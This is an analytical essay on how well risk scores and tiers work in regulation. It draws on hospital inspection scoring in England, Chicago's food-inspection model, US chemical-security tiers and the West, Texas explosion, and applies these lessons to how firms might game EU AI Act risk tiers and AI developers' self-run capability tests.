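*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) tested the tool that gave the trusts their scores. The CQC had introduced the tool, called Intelligent Monitoring, in 2013 with help from the consultants McKinsey & Company. The CQC had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 hospitals, care homes and other providers, so it planned to use such statistics to choose which trusts to visit after the first full round of inspections.

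The tool used about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, whistle-blowers' reports and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. On each one a trust received 0 for "no evidence of risk", 1 for "risk" or 2 for "elevated risk", mostly according to how far it stood from the average trust or from a target. The risk score, R, expressed the trust's total as a percentage of the worst total it could have received:

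R = sum of indicator scores ÷ (2 × number of indicators that apply to the trust)

The CQC then sorted the trusts into six bands. Band 1, the riskiest, started at 7 per cent. The boundaries below it were 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 per cent, and every trust under 2.5 per cent went into band 6.

Suppose all 150 indicators apply to a trust, so the worst possible total is 300. If the trust scores 1 on eight indicators and 2 on two, its total is 12 and R is 4 per cent, which puts it in band 4. One more "elevated risk", whichever indicator it comes from, raises R to 4.7 per cent and moves the trust up to band 3. *Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016) points out that low flu vaccination among staff counted as much as "never events", which are errors such as operating on the wrong part of the body.

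Between October 2013 and September 2015 the CQC published the results of 103 inspections at 90 trusts, 55 per cent of all trusts in England. Large teams of specialists rated each trust Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate. Griffiths and colleagues paired every rating with the trust's most recent earlier risk score, which was 77 days old on average. They counted bands 1 to 3 as high risk, as the CQC and the National Audit Office had done, and the two lower ratings as poor performance.

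| | Performing poorly | Performing well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1–3) | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Low risk (bands 4–6) | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| Total | 82 | 21 | 103 |

The bands were right in 49 cases out of 103, or 47.6 per cent. Calling every trust a poor performer would have been right 79.6 per cent of the time. Giving every trust the same label wouldn't tell a regulator where to inspect first, but the bands didn't help with that either. Inspectors found poor performance in 78 per cent of the high-risk cases and 81 per cent of the low-risk ones. If the CQC had picked 50 of the 103 cases at random, it would have found 40 poor performers on average, one more than it found using the score.

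Griffiths and colleagues tried the other four places to divide the six bands and found no significant difference at any of them. They also tested R itself, in case useful detail had been lost in the banding. In a random pairing of a poor performer with a good one, the poor performer had the higher R about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Trusts rated Good had a worse median score (4.74 per cent) than trusts rated Requires improvement (3.85 per cent).

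The score did a little better at finding the very worst trusts. Inspectors gave a rating of Inadequate in six of the 27 cases in band 1 (22 per cent) and seven of the 76 cases in the other bands (9 per cent). With so few cases, the gap could easily be luck (p = 0.08), and the researchers tried several ways of dividing the cases, of which this was the most favourable to the score. Even if the gap is real, a regulator that inspected only band 1 would have missed more than half of the Inadequate trusts.

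The CQC did not inspect trusts in random order, which weakens the test. It may have gone early to some low-scoring trusts because it had heard bad things about them, which would make the score look worse than it was. It may also have put off visits to high-scoring trusts that it thought were fine, which would make the score look better than it was. Griffiths and colleagues could not tell which had happened more often.

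### Would better weights have helped?

Equal weighting may be the problem. If death rates predict poor care and flu vaccination does not, adding them together will make the score a worse predictor than death rates alone. In *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) used regression to find the weights that best matched the ratings. They started with the first inspections of all 156 trusts, but missing data left them with 57 indicators for 120 trusts.

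When fitted to all 120 trusts, the regression reproduced 72 per cent of the ratings. The researchers then ran a harder test, closer to what a regulator would need. They fitted the weights to the half of the trusts that the CQC had inspected first and used them to predict the ratings of the other half. The formula matched the ratings of every trust in the first half but 24 per cent of those in the second, one percentage point better than chance.

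This pattern is called overfitting. With 57 weights to adjust and only about 60 trusts to match, a formula can reproduce almost any set of ratings, including chance variation that won't recur in other ratings. So nobody could have learned useful weights from half a round of hospital inspections. The result is weaker evidence that the indicators contained no information, because Allen and colleagues had to use the scores of 0, 1 and 2 in place of the underlying figures, which were incomplete, and 94 per cent of the safety scores were zero.

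General practices provide a better test because there are thousands of them. *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings* (2019), a companion study by the same four researchers, this time used the full values of 32 indicators to predict the ratings of 5,988 practices. The model got 79.7 per cent of them right, but inspectors had rated 80.5 per cent of the practices Good, so predicting Good every time would have been slightly more accurate. The model identified none of the 172 practices that inspectors rated Inadequate, and it predicted Good for 140 of them.

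The researchers' figures support a slightly more favourable view of the model than their conclusion that its predictions were little better than chance. The model placed 232 practices below Good, and inspectors rated 108 of those (47 per cent) below Good. Only 15 per cent of all practices were below Good, so an inspectorate with time for just 232 visits would have found about three times as many poor practices by following the model as by choosing at random. The real gain would be smaller, because the researchers fitted the model to these same practices. The inspectorate would still have missed 792 of the 900 poor practices.

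A weak score can therefore help inspectors decide where to go next and still be a bad guide to who needs no attention. AI laws mostly use risk tiers to decide which systems need no attention.

### How good are the inspectors?

All these studies treat the inspectors' rating as the truth. If the ratings were unreliable, even a perfect score would fail to predict them.

Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, asked members of the CQC's inspection teams to rate ten short extracts from past hospital reports, and 286 people rated them all. Agreement was fairly high, at 0.79 for individuals and 0.85 for simulated groups of five, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On one extract, however, 51 per cent chose Requires improvement and 48 per cent chose Good, and the hospital table draws the boundary between poor and good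 performance between those two ratings. Agreement in a real hospital is probably lower, because inspectors there also have to decide which wards to visit and whom to talk to, while everyone in the survey read the same words.

Inspectors who agree with one another can also be wrong about which hospitals are dangerous. *A Comparison of Regulatory Maternity Unit Ratings With Clinical Outcomes* (Henderson, Gurol‐Urganci and colleagues, 2025) compared the CQC's ratings of 156 maternity units with outcomes for 501,719 women who gave birth in them in 2018–19. Severe complications affected 1.2 per cent of mothers in units rated Outstanding, 1.3 per cent in units rated Good and 1.0 per cent in units with the two lowest ratings. The corresponding figures for babies were 4.3, 4.0 and 3.4 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the mothers and between the units, neither pattern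 was distinguishable from chance.

The ratings may still be useful, since they also cover matters such as leadership and whether staff treat patients kindly. The study also left out twins and premature births, where a unit's weaknesses might show most. But its figures give no evidence that births were safer in units rated Outstanding.

Intelligent Monitoring may have failed to predict some ratings because the inspections were noisy. This possibility weakens the criticism of the score but doesn't overturn it. The CQC would then have had two measures of quality that disagreed, and no independent way to tell which to trust.

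### Why the hospital regulators kept trying

English health care had similar tools before Intelligent Monitoring. The CQC's predecessor, the Healthcare Commission, built a system to spot statistical oddities and trigger inspections. The CQC expanded it into profiles that combined about 1,400 weighted indicators to judge each provider against 16 standards. An official told Beaussier and colleagues that these profiles had "very little traction with inspectors" because they were so complicated. For Intelligent Monitoring, the CQC switched to 150 unweighted indicators. Neither version satisfied its critics, so the number of indicators was probably not the main problem.

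Beaussier and colleagues interviewed 15 senior officials, politicians and regulators, and some of their answers concerned problems with the data. Figures arrived months late. Most covered a whole trust, so good results in one hospital could hide bad ones in another. Many indicators compared a trust with the average, so a trust with very long waiting lists would look excellent if the lists elsewhere were even longer.

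Other explanations have little to do with prediction. The health department redefined the quality of care four times in about 20 years, so regulators were designing scores to measure something whose definition kept changing. They also could not easily act on what they found, because a threat to close a town's only hospital is hardly credible. A senior civil servant said that the Healthcare Commission had identified the problems at Mid Staffordshire, a trust notorious for neglect and excess deaths, and that "nobody really reacted". Ministers would not say in advance how much bad care was acceptable, and treated each case that reached the newspapers as a failure of regulation.

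From this history the researchers draw four conditions for risk-based regulation to work:

- The regulator's goals must be clear, and people must be able to agree on trade-offs between them.
- The regulator must be able to assess the probability and consequences of bad outcomes.
- It must have a range of penalties and other tools that it can use as the risk rises.
- Politicians must tolerate bad outcomes that they accepted in advance as unlikely.

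Only one of the four concerns the accuracy of the score. A regulator could therefore fix its statistics completely and still fail.

The CQC replaced Intelligent Monitoring with a system called CQC Insight. Fenney, Baylis and colleagues looked for a published evaluation of how well Insight identifies risk and found none. They also report that, outside primary care, the CQC's approach to the analysis had changed little from Intelligent Monitoring. Their review, *Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care* (December 2025), is the most recent survey of this evidence. The CQC commissioned it from the King's Fund, a health charity, and Kieran Walshe, who co-wrote it, had also worked on the studies by Allen and Boyd, so it is not independent of the regulator or the earlier research. The review concludes that risk-based regulation is very difficult to carry out in any sector, and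 cites a 2021 review of evaluations from several fields that found little evidence that the approach consistently achieves its aims.

The Care Quality Commission's *Risk Categorisation*, a public record of the tool from March 2026, describes the simpler label that inspectors now see. The regulator refreshes about 46,000 scores every month. Each service is labelled Medium, High or Very High risk, with no low category. Four sectors, including general practice and emergency care, have their own statistical model. In the rest, the label depends on the last inspection rating and its age. A service rated Good more than six years ago is High risk. A service is Very High risk if it was rated Requires improvement more than five years ago or has operated for at least two years without a rating.

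Under these rules, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) treats a lack of information about a service as a reason for concern. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a system that nobody has examined falls into the lowest tier by default. The CQC's rules also address stale tiers by giving a good rating less weight as it ages. It is not known whether the rules pick out the worst services. The CQC says it tests the labels against inspection results, but it gives no figures. It is also developing a machine-learning model to prioritise care home inspections, which was not yet in use when it published the record.

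### Evidence that targeting can work

The same review contains two more encouraging results from health care. The Healthcare Commission once inspected a group of trusts flagged by its indicators and another group chosen at random, and found breaches of the standards more often in the flagged group. Fenney and colleagues warn that this may have been self-fulfilling, because the inspectors knew which trusts had been flagged and may have looked harder there.

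The other result comes from *Wisdom of patients* (Griffiths and Leaver, 2018), which combined patients' comments from Facebook, Twitter and two review sites into a score that was almost up to date. Trusts with better scores tended to receive better ratings, and the score could identify a high-risk group for inspection. Alex Griffiths also led the study that found Intelligent Monitoring useless for this purpose, so a general bias in favour of scores does not explain the contrast.

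Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in India, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator that normally decides which plants to inspect. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants, but the regulator could not choose where the extra visits went. According to J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, these visits had to be spread randomly across all the plants in the group, and teams of an engineer and a scientist made them.

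Doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly. The researchers suspected that this was because the extra visits had gone to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. In a working paper on the same experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group, because random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters.

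The researchers estimated a mathematical model of how the regulator and the plants respond to each other, using about 10,000 interactions between them. They then simulated what would happen if the regulator could not choose which plants to inspect. Inspections the regulator chose caused three times more pollution abatement than the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, because nobody tested the two policies side by side. But the study has an advantage over the hospital research because it measures the success of targeting by the pollution that inspections prevented, rather than by another official's opinion of the site.

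The regulator achieved this with poor information about how much each plant polluted. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

### Chicago's restaurants

Chicago's health department inspects more than 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses, most of them twice a year. In 2015 it started using a statistical model to decide which to visit first. The model changes only the order, so a restaurant with a misleadingly low score still gets its inspection, but later.

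The city trained the model on 17,075 past inspections, 14 per cent of which had found at least one critical violation, such as food at an unsafe temperature. It then back-tested the model by comparing its predictions with the results of 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014. If inspectors had followed the model's order, they would have reached the restaurants with critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average. They would also have found 69 per cent of those restaurants in the first half of the schedule, compared with about 50 per cent in a random order.

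The city published its data and code, so outsiders could check its work. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, found that the strongest predictor was which inspector had made the previous visit. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups. One group had found critical violations on 41 per cent of its visits and another on 2 per cent. According to the model's coefficients, having had an inspector from the first group at the last visit, rather than one from the second, multiplied a restaurant's odds of a new violation by about 17, other things being equal. A critical violation at the last visit multiplied the odds by only 1.5. The model could therefore rank a restaurant that had passed a strict inspector's visit as much riskier than one that had failed a lenient inspector's.

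It is unclear from the data whether the first group was stricter or had dirtier restaurants to inspect. Studies from other American states have found large differences between inspectors, so strictness is plausible. The model put all 99 restaurants that the first group had last visited near the front of the queue, and inspectors then cited 43 of them, so the variable did help to predict citations. But if the same strict inspectors tend to return to the same streets, the model's predictions may partly reflect where they work.

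The back-test also assumes that a restaurant with a violation on one day would have had it on any other day in those two months. This is doubtful for food-temperature violations, because Kannan and colleagues found more of them in summer.

Inspection results after 2015 do not confirm the gain. Inspectors found several kinds of critical violation more often on routine visits, as the city would have hoped, but they also found more when they responded to complaints. If the model had been catching problems early, there should have been fewer left for customers to complain about, or at least no more. Kannan and colleagues think stricter inspectors or a changing mix of restaurants could explain both increases.

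They also warn against judging a targeting method by its hit rate, the share of visits that find a violation. Chicago tried another system that used people's Google searches and locations to find restaurants that might have made them ill. Its hit rate was 52 per cent, against 23 per cent for routine inspections over the same period. But it led to only 132 inspections, so it found about 70 restaurants with violations, while routine inspections found more than 2,000. It also couldn't flag a restaurant until customers had fallen ill.

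### What separates the better results from the worse ones

The successes and failures differ in at least four ways, although a handful of cases cannot show how much each of them matters.

The most basic difference is that Chicago fitted its score to outcomes, deriving the weights from thousands of inspection results. The CQC and McKinsey chose their indicators by asking people what mattered for quality, then added them up. Nobody knew whether the total predicted anything until Griffiths and colleagues checked. Outcome data can mislead too, as the effect of the inspectors' groups shows, but outsiders could find that fault by examining the model.

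A model also needs enough bad outcomes to learn from. Chicago had about 2,400 inspections with a critical violation in its training data, whereas the hospital researchers had 13 Inadequate ratings. But even with 900 poor performers to learn from, the model for general practices missed most of them. It had no indicators for safety or leadership, where practices tended to do worse, and its data were more than two years old by the time the last practices were inspected. Risk scores are also less useful when bad outcomes are too common. Four in five hospital trusts were performing poorly, so the CQC would have had to visit nearly all of them even with a perfect score. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the CQC might do better to inspect every trust in turn or choose at random.

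Inspectors' local knowledge can make up for some gaps in the data, which is probably why the Indian regulator chose well with poor measurements. According to research that Fenney and colleagues summarise, the Dutch health inspectorate ran into serious problems when it moved risk assessment from local teams to national ones, because the local teams' informal knowledge of each provider had been essential for interpreting the scores. The CQC made a similar mistake when it stopped giving each inspector a regular portfolio of providers. It now lets inspectors override the risk label when they know something the data do not show.

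Risk scores are harder to evaluate when inspectors know them, because an inspector who expects to find problems may find more of them. This may have happened at the Healthcare Commission. Chicago does not show its inspectors the scores, but they can guess that a restaurant near the top of their list has a high one.

Finally, somebody has to recalibrate a score by checking it against new results and adjusting it. Chicago adopted a new food code in July 2018 with different categories of violation, so the model had been trained to predict categories that no longer existed. A year later there was still little data to retrain it on, because the city inspects some restaurants only every year or two. Kannan and colleagues recommended translating the old violations into the new categories. The CQC's monthly refresh feeds new facts into the rules but doesn't test whether the rules still predict bad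 care.

AI tiers are at a disadvantage on most of these points. Lawmakers chose the high-risk uses by judgement, much as the CQC chose its indicators, and no inspector has spent years visiting the same AI providers.

### Rare catastrophes

These studies deal with common problems, such as a poor rating, a warm refrigerator or a dirty chimney, and none tests whether a score can find the site where a disaster will happen. An inspectorate could use common problems as a proxy for the risk of disaster, on the theory that careless operators are careless about everything. But Kannan and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether compliance with inspections reduces outbreaks of food poisoning even in restaurants, where the link seems obvious.

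Terrible events can also be hard to detect in statistics. Beaussier and colleagues give two examples from England: the deaths of babies after heart surgery in Bristol, and Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients over many years. Neither would necessarily have stood out at the usual levels of statistical confidence. A threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged many innocent doctors and hospitals.

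For the rarest disasters, it may be impossible to test a risk score. If 1,000 chemical plants each had a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophic explosion in any year, there would be about one explosion a decade. Researchers would have to wait around 130 years to observe 13 explosions, the same as the number of Inadequate ratings in the hospital study. Those 13 ratings were too few to establish whether the CQC's top band was better than chance.

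## What happens when firms supply the facts that set their tier?

A tiering rule that tracks the hazard well can still assign the wrong tier if the facts it uses are wrong. Under the EU AI Act, most of those facts come from the provider, which has a financial interest in which tier its system gets. From 2007 to 2023, a US programme for securing chemical plants similarly relied on firms to supply the facts, and federal auditors recalculated a random sample of the figures they had reported.

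### How a chemical site got its tier

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007 to find the sites where terrorists could do the most harm. DHS listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold for each, above which a site had to report. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which can burn if released, and 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon. The rule covered food factories, universities and warehouses as well as chemical plants.

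A site above a threshold filled in the Top-Screen, an online questionnaire about its chemicals. Software then estimated the harm from three kinds of attack: releasing a chemical at the site, stealing it, or sabotaging a shipment. If the estimate looked high enough, DHS gave the site a provisional tier from 1 (the riskiest) to 4. The site then submitted a fuller assessment of its weaknesses, received a final tier, wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards and let inspectors in. A site that DHS did not consider high-risk had no further duties. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), an audit for Congress, about 37,000 sites had reported by then, and DHS had rated about 2,900 of them high-risk.

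For toxic chemicals, the site also had to calculate the "Distance of Concern", the radius within which a toxic cloud could kill or seriously injure people after a short exposure. DHS used that radius to estimate how many people an attack would kill, so an error in the radius led to an error in the estimate.

### What the auditors found

GAO drew a random sample of 475 sites from all those that had reported since 2007, including sites that DHS had set aside as low-risk. In the sample, 91 sites held toxic chemicals above the threshold. The auditors entered each site's reported chemicals, quantities and terrain into the online tool that DHS told sites to use, and compared the result with the distance the site had reported.

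They estimated that more than 2,700 of some 6,400 sites with toxic chemicals, or at least 44 per cent, had misreported the distance. These deliberately cautious figures come from the low end of the statistical range, and the central estimates are 4,173 of 7,749 sites, or 54 per cent. At least 1,200 sites had reported too short a distance, and the central estimate is 2,384.

One site held more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a gas used as fertiliser, and reported that a release could hurt people up to 0.9 miles away. The correct distance was at least 2.4 miles. Because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, the site had left out about six-sevenths of the area in which people could have been hurt.

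The auditors checked only the arithmetic. If a site had understated how much ammonia it stored, they would have used the same false number and found nothing wrong.

DHS could have done these checks itself, since it already held all the data. Its officials told GAO that they did not because most sites would know the online tool from dealing with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). DHS verified questionnaires only from sites it had already rated high-risk. It might therefore correct a distance that a site had overstated, but it would miss one understated enough to keep the site out of the tiers.

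The effect on the tiers was much smaller than the error rate suggests. DHS reran its model for the sampled sites and found only one that might be in the wrong tier. That extrapolates to about 85 sites nationally, but with only one case, the true number could have been anywhere from 2 to 543. GAO had no access to the model and could not check the result. If the result is right, most of the mistakes did not change a site's tier, because distance was one of several inputs and many sites were far from a tier boundary.

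### Careless or dishonest?

The auditors did not accuse the sites of cheating, and the error could have been an honest mistake. EPA wanted to know about accidents, so it let firms factor in dikes, drains and enclosures that would contain a spill. DHS was worried about deliberate attacks and told firms to leave those protections out. A manager who copied the EPA figure into the DHS form would have reported too short a distance without meaning to deceive anyone.

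The direction of the errors could also reveal gaming, because a firm that wanted to avoid regulation would understate its distance, while a careless firm might err either way. The published estimates imply that 49 of the 91 sites in the sample misreported, and that 28 of those understated their distance. If errors were equally likely to go either way, 28 or more of the 49 would be too short about one time in five, so the pattern is not good evidence of gaming. It doesn't rule gaming out either, since a few dishonest firms would be undetectable among so many careless ones.

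Even a much more lopsided result would have been ambiguous, because the mix-up with EPA's rules also lowered the reported figure. To tell cheating from confusion, an investigator would have needed further evidence, such as evidence that sites just inside the high-risk boundary erred downwards more often than sites far from it.

Inspectors could check a firm's claims more easily when they could see what it had described. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reports that one firm's security plan listed a chain-link fence and an alarmed gate on the cage that held its chemicals, but inspectors found neither. The 2015 audit found that 34 of the first 69 inspected sites were late on at least one measure they had promised.

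After that, recorded problems almost disappeared. From late 2013 to May 2018, DHS carried out 3,553 of these inspections and ordered corrections at only two sites. Officials credited their help with compliance, which probably explains part of the drop. But they also telephoned firms before inspections to help them prepare, and they could settle a problem without a formal order. The low number of orders is therefore weak evidence of conditions at the sites on an ordinary day.

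### The department's own mistakes

DHS also made errors. In 2010 officials discovered that a mistake in their formula had overstated the risk at some sites, about 100 of which should not have been in the programme. The department took roughly another year and a half to tell the sites. In late 2012 officials found that they had also miscalculated the risk for about 150 sites in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. These were rule errors, which honest reporting by firms would not have prevented.

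In 2013 GAO found that the model also treated every site as equally vulnerable to attack, whatever its location or security. For 90 per cent of the sites assigned to a tier, it used no information about what terrorists were likely to target.

DHS responded with a new model and questionnaire in October 2016. Sites now reported their chemicals, quantities and storage conditions, and DHS modelled the affected area instead of having sites calculate the distance. Staff also began to check nearly all questionnaires by hand before assigning a tier. By February 2018 they had rejected 1,956 submissions from 1,799 sites, mostly for common mistakes such as a wrong flammability rating.

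By then the department had put 29,195 sites through the new model. GAO gives the results for the 26,828 that DHS had assessed before:

| Change under the new model | Sites |
|---|---|
| Had no tier, now in one | 889 |
| Moved to a different tier | 1,345 |
| Had a tier, now in none | 430 |

The total of 3,500 sites that ended up in a tier suggests that about 1,000 kept the tier they already had. So nearly two-thirds of the roughly 2,800 sites with an earlier tier either changed tiers or dropped out of them. More than a quarter of the previously assessed sites that the new model rated high-risk had been outside the tiers before.

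Some sites changed tier because they had bought or got rid of chemicals since they last reported. Others moved because DHS changed how it estimated the harm from stolen chemicals, or where it assumed people lived. The number of changes is therefore not a count of earlier mistakes. Nobody had an independent measure of which sites terrorists could use, so the new tiers may have been better than the old ones without being right. But a firm moved after years in one tier could reasonably conclude that its assignment depended a good deal on the version of the software.

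The programme no longer exists because Congress let its legal authority lapse in July 2023, and high-risk sites now manage their own security risks, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. These sites can no longer have employees checked against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private firms cannot consult themselves. The responsible agency's staff for the chemical sector fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in fiscal year 2025. In 2025, 89 million people lived or worked near a site with high-risk chemicals.

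### The plant that never reported

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser store in the small town of West, Texas, heated the ammonium nitrate inside, and about thirty tons exploded, according to *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016), an announcement from the CSB, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents. The CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) reports that the explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people. The blast also damaged schools, a nursing home and an apartment complex.

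The company had not reported to the chemical-security programme. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said that the plant was known to hold far more than the reporting threshold, yet DHS had not known it existed until it blew up. Processing Magazine's *Texas fertilizer plant failed to report ammonium nitrate amounts* quotes him as calling the company "willfully off the grid". The company clearly failed to report, but Thompson was inferring that it did so wilfully. A rural fertiliser business may not have thought of itself as a target for terrorists. Others missed the hazard too. The CSB report discusses surveys by the company's insurer that did not cover the dangers of ammonium nitrate.

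The West plant had no tier because DHS had never considered its risk, though the case is sometimes described as a failure of risk tiers. Reporting might not have prevented the explosion, since the programme's standards were meant to stop attackers and covered matters such as fences, access and cybersecurity. But a federal agency would at least have known that the ammonium nitrate was there.

The disaster made officials look for other missing sites. Testifying to a congressional committee for GAO, Anderson (2019) reported in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that state records in Texas and Alabama showed more holders of ammonium nitrate than had reported to DHS. Some of those that had not reported were exempt, and others may have broken the rule. DHS also compared its list with EPA's and wrote to about 3,300 sites that seemed to be missing from its own. Nearly half had already reported,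 but the records did not match well enough to show it. Another 1,056 did have to report.

Only 24 of those 1,056, or 2.3 per cent, turned out to be high-risk, with another 44 still under review in 2015. Among all the sites that had reported, the share was about 8 per cent. This is mild evidence that most of the missing sites were ignorant or careless, because firms hiding from regulation ought to be riskier than average. But DHS found these sites on EPA's list, so they had already made themselves known to one federal regulator. A firm that avoided every agency would not have appeared in the comparison.

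Firms risked little by not reporting. DHS could fine a site up to $25,000 a day for defying an order. But apart from the two orders for corrections, GAO counted five orders that led to penalties between fiscal year 2015 and mid-2018, and those penalties totaled $38,691.88. Two of the five orders were for failing to submit the questionnaire.

### Changing the site or changing the paperwork

A firm can also leave a tier honestly. The number of chemical sites with a final tier fell from about 3,500 in January 2013 to about 2,900 in April 2015, and officials told GAO that about 600 sites were no longer covered. Any site that left because it had replaced a toxic chemical with a harmless one did what the programme intended.

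Other ways of cutting the stock on site did less to reduce the danger. A United Steelworkers representative told a Senate committee in 2014 that members had seen rail cars full of hazardous chemicals standing for days just outside a plant's fence, near homes and a busy road. Chemicals in these cars did not count towards the site's total and were easier to steal. DHS did not ask firms how they had reduced their holdings, so it could not tell how much of the fall in numbers reflected a real reduction in danger.

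Gaming is hard to prove because investigators have to show that the reported number changed while the hazard did not, and that neither chance nor honest confusion explains the gap. The chemical audit could not show this, but other regulated fields offer better conditions for testing it.

Some American banking rules, for example, start to apply when a bank's assets pass a fixed amount. Suppose the line is $10 billion, and 32 banks sit just below it while only eight sit just above. If each of the 40 were equally likely to fall on either side, 32 or more would land below the line less than once in 10,000 tries. A careful researcher would also check the years before the rule existed, since the rule could not explain a gap that was already there. But a cluster below the line proves only that banks respond to it. Some may really have decided not to grow, while others may only have moved assets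 off their books for the reporting date. Comparing banks' assets on the reporting date with their assets in an ordinary week would help to distinguish the two.

An American nursing home's public star rating combines inspectors' findings with figures that the home supplies, which allows a different test. If the supplied figures improve and the inspectors' findings do not, the home may have learned to report better figures without improving care, or it may have improved something that inspectors do not check. Gaming is the more likely explanation if the mismatch is largest among homes that need only a few more points for another star, because there is no reason to expect honest improvement to depend on how close a home is to the next star.

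Air pollution monitoring comes closest to a clean experiment. Some American air monitors take samples only every sixth day, on a schedule published in advance, while satellites can measure haze on the other days too. Sampling days rotate through the week, so over many years neither weekday traffic nor weather could explain a persistent difference between sampled and unsampled days. If satellite data showed consistently cleaner air on sampled days over that period, the best explanation would be that someone was timing their emissions around the schedule.

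In each of these cases, the researcher needs either a sharp numerical boundary or a second measurement that the firm doesn't control, and AI tiers mostly lack both.

### What an AI provider could gain

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, a trade-press article (Mills, 2026), reports a European Commission forecast of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. A large software company would hardly notice this expense, but at the top of the range, a small firm that sells a €5,000 recruitment tool to eight customers would spend about as much on compliance as it earns from the tool.

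A provider saves the most by describing its system's purpose so that the system falls outside Annex III altogether, because the provider then avoids even the paperwork that the Article 6(3) filter requires. Providers therefore have the strongest incentive to use the kind of avoidance that leaves authorities the least to review.

The easiest way for a firm to lower its tier would be to change the product's description and keep the product the same. Suppose a firm makes software for judges that reads a case file and suggests how to rule. Helping a court apply the law is a listed use, and suggesting a ruling goes well beyond preparation. The firm could remove the suggestion and call the product a legal search tool, which would be an honest way to avoid the higher tier and would probably make the product safer. Or it could keep the same model and list precedents by "relevance", always starting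 with those that support the ruling the model would have suggested. The documentation would describe a preparatory task, but the product might influence a busy judge almost as much as before.

A firm could also add a largely nominal human step, because two of the filter's conditions apply only when a person has already finished the work that the system checks. The provider might instruct users to enter a provisional decision before they see the system's output, knowing that most will click through and wait for the answer. This could work for systems that assess documents, evidence or equipment, but not for systems that score individuals, such as the CV-ranking program, because systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

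### What stands in the way

The Commission's draft guidelines make the crudest ways of gaming the tiers harder, because under them a system's purpose depends on everything the provider publishes, and linked components count as one system. The chemical rules counted only what was inside the fence, so firms could keep chemicals out of the count by leaving them in rail cars outside it.

But a consistent description can still be false. If a provider keeps recruitment out of all its written material while its sales staff demonstrate CV ranking in private calls, an authority would have little to compare the description against.

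Customers might notice when a firm puts its system in the wrong tier. Deployers are encouraged to look up a claimed exemption in the EU database before they buy, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a legal newsletter's summary (datalawgy, 2026). This should help with honest mistakes, but it is a weaker check on gaming, because deployers of high-risk systems have duties of their own and may prefer the lower tier.

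That leaves fines. The largest sum in the Act, €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, is for banned practices, so it is the wrong figure to set against a provider that misuses the filter. Under Article 80, a provider that corrects its classification in time pays a fine only if the authority proves evasion, so deterrence depends on the odds. Cheating pays, in purely financial terms, when

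C > q × F

where C is the cost the firm avoids, q the probability that an authority both finds the system and proves intent, and F the fine. Suppose an authority examines one exempted system in 20 and can prove intent in one out of five cases of cheating. Then q is 1 per cent, and the fine would have to exceed about €4 million to outweigh a saving of €40,400. The calculation leaves out reputation, lawsuits and conscience, all of which matter to real firms.

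Proving intent is the weak point. In the chemical audit, it was hard to tell cheating from confusion even though anyone could recompute the right number. Whether a task is "preparatory" is a matter of judgement, so a provider can nearly always argue for its reading. If it loses the argument, it can correct the classification and will only have paid the costs of compliance later than its competitors, and if nobody questions the classification, it avoids those costs altogether.

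All of this is prediction, because Article 6 does not apply yet and there is no documented case of a firm misusing the filter. The chemical programme suggests that the first wrong classifications may be mistakes rather than deliberate misuse. Its firms had a clear motive to shorten their distances, but their errors were about what one would expect from people who had misread the instructions.

### When the developer sets the test

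The largest AI developers also supply the evidence for their own tiers, but in the form of test results. They choose the tests and run many of them themselves.

A test of this kind can show that a model is able to do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 10 per cent of attempts. A company that gives it one attempt will most likely record a failure, while a company that gives it 20 independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. The same model may therefore end up in different tiers, even if both companies publish exactly what they did.

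The two chemical distances differed for a similar reason. EPA let firms count the dikes and drains, and DHS did not, because an attacker might get past them. A developer can likewise test a model with its safeguards on, so that it refuses dangerous requests, or with them off. The first test covers ordinary users who ask for something dangerous, but the second is needed to judge the risk if somebody steals the model or finds a way around its refusals. A company that uses the first result to judge that risk will, intentionally or not, place its model in too low a tier.

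Deliberate under-testing would be very hard to recognise from outside, because a company short of time before a launch also has an honest reason to run fewer attempts, and a commercial reason to accept the result. Developers' incentives suggest that they will choose lenient tests to stay in a lower tier, but this is a prediction, like those about the filter. Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 is evidence against it, since the company applied the stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. This is only one case, however, and Anthropic was following its own policy for uncertain cases, which it can change.

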